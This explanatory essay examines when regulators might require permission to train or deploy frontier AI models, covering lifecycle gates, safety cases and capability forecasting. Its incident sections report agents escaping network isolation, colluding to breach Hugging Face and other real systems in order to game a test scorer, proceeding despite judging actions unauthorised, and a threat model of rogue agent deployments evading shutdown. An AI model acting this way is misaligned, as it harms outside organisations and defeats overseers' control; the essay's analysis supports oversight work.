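# Permission to train and permission to deploy advanced AI models

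## What are the stages of a model's life, and what is a gate?

Advanced AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, are general-purpose systems near the limit of what the field can build. They can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them in steps that take months. Anyone who wants a company to prove that its model is safe therefore has to decide at which step to require the proof. They could require it before a large training run, during the run, before the company's own staff use the model, before the public gets access, or before the company publishes the model for anyone to download. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants settled similar questions decades ago, but people who agree that some proof is necessary for AI still often disagree about when.

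### From plan to published weights

A model starts as a plan. Engineers choose the architecture (the layout of the network), the training data and the amount of computing, and they try out ideas on smaller models. This work is already expensive. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which tallied one laboratory's computing for a model named Moshi, found that final training runs took between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the total, depending on the component and the phase. Experiments used the rest. Moshi is far smaller than a frontier model, so the shares may not carry over, but developers clearly spend money before final training begins. A reviewer at this stage can examine forecasts, results from earlier models and the company's security. The planned model does not exist yet, so it cannot be tested or hurt anyone. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)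 counts the selection of training data among the decisions that a developer cannot revise once the model is public.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest part of training, despite its name. The model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It stores what it learns in its weights, a very long list of numbers that fits in a computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a US approval scheme, put the cost of training that year's most capable models at over a hundred million dollars and cited a projection of one billion by 2027. The developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. At this stage, the main danger to outsiders is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

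In the reinforcement learning (RL) phase, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks and adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Many of these tasks involve running code and using tools, so a containment failure can affect people outside the company. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Developers can also pause at this phase. A month earlier, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. RL may take a growing share of training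 budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million parameters (weights), the best share of the budget to spend on RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Commercial models are far larger, so the trend is suggestive at most.

Testing is most intense once training is nearly done and the developer has spent most of the money. Staff and contractors measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into doing harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that company policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The people at risk are the testers and the owners of any system the model can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers'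 models, and OpenAI concluded that isolated test environments alone cannot contain highly capable models.

Next, the company's employees start using the model, which is now complete or nearly complete, so reviewers can examine it as a whole. Outsiders don't see this stage, but the model's access widens considerably. At OpenAI, according to IT之家, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. People disagree about whether this internal use counts as deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to real-world tasks, which includes work inside the company. The compliance process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to outsiders, but covers internal use only in some cases.

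A hosted release opens the model to the public through the developer's own servers. The developer can watch how people use it, tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. Users also discover things that testers missed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how people learned that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and how, years after GPT-3's launch, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction.

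Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how one published model becomes many as users retrain it, remove its safeguards, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and upload the results. The developer can test the original and estimate how much more dangerous it becomes without safeguards, but it cannot test every modified version. Weights can also become public without the developer intending it. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites within a week.

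This order is a simplification. A company may never release a model and may sell only what the model helps it invent. Developers also divide the work differently. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage, and acknowledges that developers name and think of these steps differently. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses industry standards to list at least fifteen stages, then groups them into five. The line between pretraining and RL could also fade. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares separate phases with unified training, which mixes some of the later material into pretraining. If that practice spreads, there will be no clear point at which to apply a rule written for "before the RL phase".

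### Four questions about any gate

A gate is a point in this sequence that the developer may not pass without meeting a stated condition. The term comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. *Certified Safe* applied it to AI, dividing a model's life into five phases, from first ideas to the period after release, with a gate at the end of each. A training gate comes before or during a training run, and a release gate comes before people outside the company get access. Understanding a particular gate requires knowing what it blocks, who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if no decision is made.

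Deployment and further development can have separate gates, set at different levels of danger. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI's first safety framework allowed the company to deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards, but to continue developing models that scored "high". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept a similar two-level structure. A model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

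A gate also needs a rule for which models must stop at it. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A standard estimate for pretraining is 6 × N × T, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens processed. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, if every parameter takes part in processing every token. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as a threshold that perhaps no model had yet crossed, and *Certified Safe* uses the same threshold for pretraining and later fine-tuning combined.

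Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can verify it. RL makes it harder to count, because generating the model's many attempts uses compute, as does learning from them. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative each year as algorithms improve. *Certified Safe* points out that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Effective compute is meant to adjust training compute for better algorithms, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability.

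Proposals with similar names differ most in who decides. Under notification, the developer tells an authority that it is about to take a step and then takes it, and the authority cannot refuse. *Certified Safe* starts with notification, in the form of a report of planned compute, used to separate large projects from small ones, and then moves to requiring the authority's consent.

Under company self-review, the developer sets the condition and judges whether it has met it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Such reviews can constrain a developer, as when OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under its own standards. But the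 company making the decision also bears the cost of delay, and it can rewrite the standards.

Outside experts may take part without changing who decides. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to checkpoints, source code or monitoring systems at OpenAI. The article described access and public reporting, but no power to stop a training run or a release.

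Outside approval means the developer needs an authority's consent. A refusal need not be final. Under the "release gate regulation" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a regulator that doubts a model's safety could require more tests, more safeguards or further training before it authorises deployment. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls is effectively an approval regulator. That is a fair description when the developer hosts the model and can switch it off, but not when the weights have been published, because nobody can recall them.

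The evidence at a gate may be a test score, a checklist or an argument. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions of use. It has four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes evaluations, expert consultation and reports from outside testers. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as access through an online account and a limit on further training, beyond which the developer must write a new case. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

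Safety cases spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules did not make companies think about safety as a whole. Critics of safety cases say they can produce false confidence, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI companies have started to use safety cases before deployment. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover RL training only, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star", which is far from what aviation or nuclear regulators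 expect.

The last question, about silence, can decide whether a gate works at all. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If the agency did nothing, the drug could go on sale. An approval rule with that default is close to notification plus a waiting period. *Certified Safe* has the opposite default for training, since the developer may not start without an authorisation. When a regulator is slow, the first default may expose the public to unsafe products, while the second delays the developer, whose expensive chips may stand idle. Defaults can also take effect within minutes. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false.

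### A licence to develop, a licence to deploy, or both

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed that governments consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially one to develop it too. Much of the later debate has framed the choice in the same way. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

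The licence to deploy is modelled on drug regulation. A developer gets and keeps it by demonstrating compliance with a set of safety standards. The case for it is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a public model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread quickly once a model is released. Penalties after the fact come too late for harms as large as those capabilities could cause.

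Anderljung and colleagues thought this licence might be inadequate on its own if models could cause large-scale harm. Someone can steal or leak a model before release. Companies give unreleased models to crowdworkers and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on sale. Overseeing development would also help the regulator learn about the technology. The development licence they had in mind would require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cited as precedents the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights and the US programme that registers people who hold dangerous pathogens.

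They attached conditions to both. They argued that licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities and might have been excessive for the models of 2023. Rushed rules could lock in immature standards, strengthen established companies and hinder safety research. Those remain the core objections to both kinds of gate, and they apply more strongly to a training gate, which would cover research that may never become a product.

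The reasons for a development licence also apply at different times. Protection against theft has to be in place by the time there are weights worth stealing. Worries about internal use call for a check after most of the training and before staff get the model. For both purposes, it would be enough for a regulator to judge the company's security and procedures, without predicting before a run whether the finished model will be safe. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator also examine the developer's forecasts before a run, because training itself may be risky when a developer expects novel capabilities. It accepts, though, that a first version of the regime might include only approval before release, and add approval before training once models become more likely targets for theft.

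What any licence can achieve depends on how much the developer has already spent, what a reviewer can examine, and whom the model can reach.

| Stage | What the developer has spent | What exists to test | Who is exposed | Gate that could stand before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Research staff and experiments | Forecasts, earlier models, security arrangements | Nobody, from this model | None |
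| Pretraining | The above, plus a rising bill for the main run | Checkpoints | Mainly the developer, and the public if thieves take the weights | Training gate, before the run |
| RL phase | Most or all of pretraining, plus a growing RL bill | Checkpoints that can act and use tools | Owners of outside systems, if containment fails | Training gate, during the run |
| Testing | Nearly all training costs | A finished or nearly finished model | Testers, and owners of systems within reach | Training gate, where tests use checkpoints |
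| Internal use | Nearly all training and testing costs | The model with its safeguards and internal access | Staff, company systems, and outsiders the model can reach | Gate on internal use |
| Hosted release | All development costs, plus the cost of serving users | The model as the public will use it | Users and anyone they could harm, until the developer withdraws it | Release gate |
| Weight release | All development costs | The original model, and estimates of its behaviour without safeguards | Anyone, with no means of recall | Release gate |

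## What harm can a model do before it is released?

In a short essay published in January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that a company can endanger people who have never dealt with it merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. A release gate may therefore not be enough, because it protects people only from what happens after release. METR wrote that testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because the main risk falls on the buyer, and that it would suit AI too if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

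METR described three ways a model could cause harm before release. First, it could be stolen, a risk Anderljung and colleagues had also raised. METR added that thieves might want the research secrets behind a model as well as its weights, and that neither testing nor ending the training run removes the risk. Second, employees could misuse a model that outsiders have never heard of, and testing it after staff have started using it would be too late to prevent this. Third, the model could act in ways nobody intended. This worry concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. METR suggested that agents, possibly while still in training, could sabotage AI research, copy their own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them.

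METR recommended that companies forecast what a model will be able to do, test it before widespread internal use, secure their weights before building anything more powerful, monitor their own systems, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but it did not ask for a licence to train. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, starts from similar worries but argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build at all and require safety guarantees before development starts. So one can accept METR's whole account of the danger and still oppose requiring permission to train, on the grounds that early testing and good security are enough.

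When METR published the essay, much of this was prediction. The incidents of 2026 allow a comparison.

### What the agents did

The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents. In early July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. It explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they had got around both restrictions by 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over about two days they ran code on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

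Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The figures are approximate because the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training.

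Those earlier incidents matter for the timing of a gate. The attack happened during testing, but OpenAI traced the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent in an RL run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By late May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's internal teams had noticed. The model mostly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release gate would never have applied to it.

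After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six, across three models, that led to a breach. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in cases going back to April. The tests ran in an outside contractor's environment. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

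In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before it disappeared from the public registry. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic did not say for each run whether it took place before the model's release, so these cases support METR's argument less directly than OpenAI's case does. They do show that a test can harm outsiders even when the developer believes it is isolated.

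The incident of 20 September happened in the RL phase and was much smaller, involving only one agent. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. According to a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent found a way to reach a public chatbot, tested it by asking for the capital of France, and then sent it 18 more questions. OpenAI described no damage to outsiders and called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

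But this happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security in response to the July attack. The company's safety case for the run had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did produce an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Even a careful safety case can rest on a false claim about a network, which is a reason to test such claims before a run.

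Less is public about other cases. Global News reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. IT Brief New Zealand reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, during internal use, tried and failed to get into computing resources belonging to other employees, which OpenAI rated as low severity.

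Nobody has a reliable total of the harms models have done before release. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his office claims "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested that claim, and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers, but METR's list includes agents that faked results or acted against a user's wishes. The two counts measure different things, and neither gives the number of harms that occurred before release.

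### Theft and misuse by employees

The evidence for METR's other two routes is much weaker. Janků cited the LLaMA leak as proof that dangerous models could be leaked before deployment. But Meta had already chosen to share those weights with outside researchers, and a rule requiring permission for release would have applied to that decision if it covered sharing with researchers.

The nearest case in 2026 is also ambiguous. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) describes hackers getting into Claude Mythos while Anthropic was restricting access to it because of its cybersecurity abilities. The lapse was serious, but the company can shut out intruders, which it could not do if they had copied the model's weights. The breach also happened during a limited release rather than before release.

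In October, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the charge is true, this was espionage by an insider who used AI to search for documents. METR was concerned about a different danger, that a few people would secretly decide how to use an extremely capable system.

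In the same article, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that staff had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information relatively easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states. These warnings are evidence of weak defences and fit METR's argument, but none of these cases involved the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

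### Would better security have been enough?

Many people attribute the incidents to failures of containment and test set-up. If that is right, companies need better isolation, closer monitoring and clearer instructions to their agents. Requiring permission to train would then be a slow and costly way to get improvements that security engineers can make without it.

The companies' own reports give this reading a good deal of support. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts, in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It had not switched them on for the July tests. When it later ran them on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the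 model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its tests, and in July it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning of the model's tendency to act as its developer intends. (The harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools.)

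OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS, a cybersecurity research firm, treated the breach as a lapse in monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

The July attack and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests that developers run to judge whether a model is dangerous. Developers switch off the usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them. Under any kind of gate, a rule that demands more evidence about dangerous capabilities will lead to more of these tests, so it also needs to require containment.

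OpenAI attributed the incident to misalignment as well as to missing safeguards. It found that complex forms of cheating, and unauthorised communication between agents, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the July model. Training had then reinforced some of the cheating. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead, while others refused to take part. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to misbehave.

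In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The test's set-up may still have contributed. A similar AISI test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to two unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI noted that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

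Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its July explanation, which relied on Claude's stated reasoning to establish that the models believed they were in a simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It now identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

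Security failures explain why the agents could reach outside systems, but only partly why they attacked them. That makes a good case for checks before testing, but it doesn't show that a government should have to approve training runs. A reviewer who examined OpenAI's plans in April could hardly have spotted software flaws that nobody knew about, but could have learned that monitoring covered training and not tests. A binding security standard could require monitoring during tests without requiring permission to train, and OpenAI has since made such monitoring a condition of its own most sensitive work.

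People still disagree about whether AI companies have enough incentive to slow down for security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NDTV, thinks that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If he is right, companies will not meet a standard unless someone can stop them when they fall short. OpenAI did pause training and accept delays, which is some evidence against his view, but it did so only after the attack, although its staff had first seen the warning signs in May.

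### Which harms remain hypothetical

The harms on record are intrusions, stolen credentials and exposed data, along with the cost of cleaning up. Nobody has shown that an unreleased model helped to build a weapon, that employees used one to gain power in secret, or that an agent sabotaged AI research in the way METR feared. Anthropic reported that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of its three incidents. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, but OpenAI did not report any copying of weights.

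The agents were also trying to pass a test, a narrower aim than the word "rogue" suggests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is only partly reassuring, since a narrow aim was enough to cause a large intrusion.

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed a more serious danger, that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to detect it and shut it down. This was not a strict audit, because the companies took part voluntarily and any of them could have withdrawn silently or redacted its information. The July attack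 looks a lot like the small version, since hundreds of agents worked together for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing and shut them down. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the July investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. METR had made a similar forecast in the spring, when it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

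## What can be known about a model before it is trained?

Requiring permission before training would let a regulator act early enough to prevent all of these harms. The main objection is that the model would not exist yet, so the reviewer could not question it, attack its safeguards or watch it use tools, and would have to rely on the developer's predictions. If those predictions are poor, a regulator can only approve nearly every run or block some because of fears that nobody can test. The objection therefore depends on how well developers can predict and on how much a safety argument needs predictions.

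### What scaling laws predict

Developers are good at forecasting one property of an untrained model, which is how accurately it will predict text. At every position in a text, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

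In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed that the loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. It follows a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, at DeepMind, refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

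L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. L stays above 1.69 however large N and T are, because no model can predict text perfectly. The team found the constants by fitting a curve to the results of training over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters.

Anyone can use the formula to forecast a larger model's loss before spending anything on training it. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss should be 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Compute is roughly 6 × N × T, so a developer with ten times the compute can raise both N and T by a factor of 3.2, which lowers the forecast to 1.690 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

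Forecasts of a model's performance can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning test, smaller models had scored worse as their size increased, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

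The formula can't predict such changes because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, such as spotting a flaw in a program, and a larger model raises its probability for the right token from 1 to 90 per cent. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045, so a dangerous skill could appear without a visible change in the loss curve.

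### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do not grow as smoothly as the loss falls, so developers cannot predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered published results for several families of models and plotted the scores against training compute. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved steeply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold varied between families.

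Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. Suppose a model must get five digits right to earn any credit. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, its score on the whole answer rises from 3 to 59 per cent, which looks like a leap. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models on purpose by choosing suitable scoring methods.

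Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scores could hide gradual progress, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both the gradual progress and the sudden jumps in scores matter to a regulator. An attack on a computer network may need twenty steps to go right in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of its attacks, and at 95 per cent it completes about 36 per cent. Successful attacks can therefore rise sharply even if the model improves gradually at each step. A developer that measures how well its smaller models perform each step may be able to predict the jump, provided it has thought of the right attack.

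Developers often have not been able to predict a model's abilities from its loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

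### How wrong recent forecasts have been

Forecasters have also tried to predict abilities directly from trends in test scores. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its early trend showed this length doubling every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared that forecast with later models and found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted length one to three months early. At that rate of doubling, they could complete tasks 10 to 35 per cent longer than forecast. A cautious developer could allow for an error of this size with a safety margin.

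Other errors have been larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compared Claude Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The company appeared to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Pretraining loss also departed from its previous trend in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

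This is consistent with scaling laws, which predict loss from planned compute and a known training method. Cotra and colleagues measured loss over calendar time, during which OpenAI changed both. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing. OpenAI may well have predicted each of its own models accurately while outsiders who extended the public trend were badly wrong. A regulator would therefore need the developer's small-scale results and someone able to check them. Prediction may soon become harder even for insiders, since AI has already helped design OpenAI's latest models and Pachocki thinks a rush of new pretraining methods is conceivable as early as 2027.

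Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token without making them any better, so a regulator can't directly compare that figure across companies.

### Why reinforcement learning makes forecasts worse

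Developers learn only about pretraining from the loss curve. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that developers can use the loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that the loss does not depend on the RL phase. Models learn to write code and solve scientific problems in that phase, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

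Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. According to OpenAI, this step-by-step reasoning does not reduce the loss at all, yet it greatly increases what a model can do. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points for other models. It also tested several kinds of trend line by how well each predicted data it had not seen. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with a growing focus on reinforcement learning (RL). Companies changed other things as well, so the timing does not show that RL caused the speed-up, but a forecaster who had drawn one line through the scores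 in mid-2024 would have missed it.

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and the later phases only draw them out. GPT-4 could already make use of step-by-step reasoning, and that discovery led to reasoning models. If he is right, the loss still determines how far RL can go, but nobody knew how far that was until researchers had invented the method. A forecast made before pretraining would have to allow for RL techniques that do not exist yet. Forecasting is easier after pretraining because the developer can try RL on a small scale with the actual model, as OpenAI did before its largest planned run.

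### What a safety argument can rest on instead

A developer can still argue before a training run that it is safe to start. Most of that argument has to be about the company, because a reviewer can inspect the company before training begins.

Before training, a developer can make one claim about the model itself, an upper bound on its capabilities. The developer starts from the strongest model that testers have examined, estimates how much more effective compute the new run will use, and argues that the increase is too small to produce a particular danger. Scores for individual steps of a dangerous task strengthen the argument because they show how close the earlier model came to completing it. A large margin also helps, given the errors of 2026.

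Raw training compute would be a poor basis for the estimate. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish, who is also now at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. An upper bound also cannot rule out a danger that the previous model already poses. After July, OpenAI could hardly argue that its next model would be unable to break into other companies' servers.

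Before training starts, a reviewer can test how well the model's weights will be protected, because the computers, access rules and staff are already in place. For example, the reviewer can hire people to try to steal a file from the cluster. The developer still needs some idea of how valuable the model will be, since that determines who will try to steal it, and a company that plans for criminals may not be ready for a foreign government.

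Alignment methods are harder to judge. The developer can show how they worked on its last model, whether rewards in training encouraged cheating, and whether monitors caught it. This evidence is relevant, since OpenAI traced some of the July model's behaviour to cheating that training had reinforced. But nobody can show that the methods will work as well on a stronger model. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing alignment to get worse as loss falls, and expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

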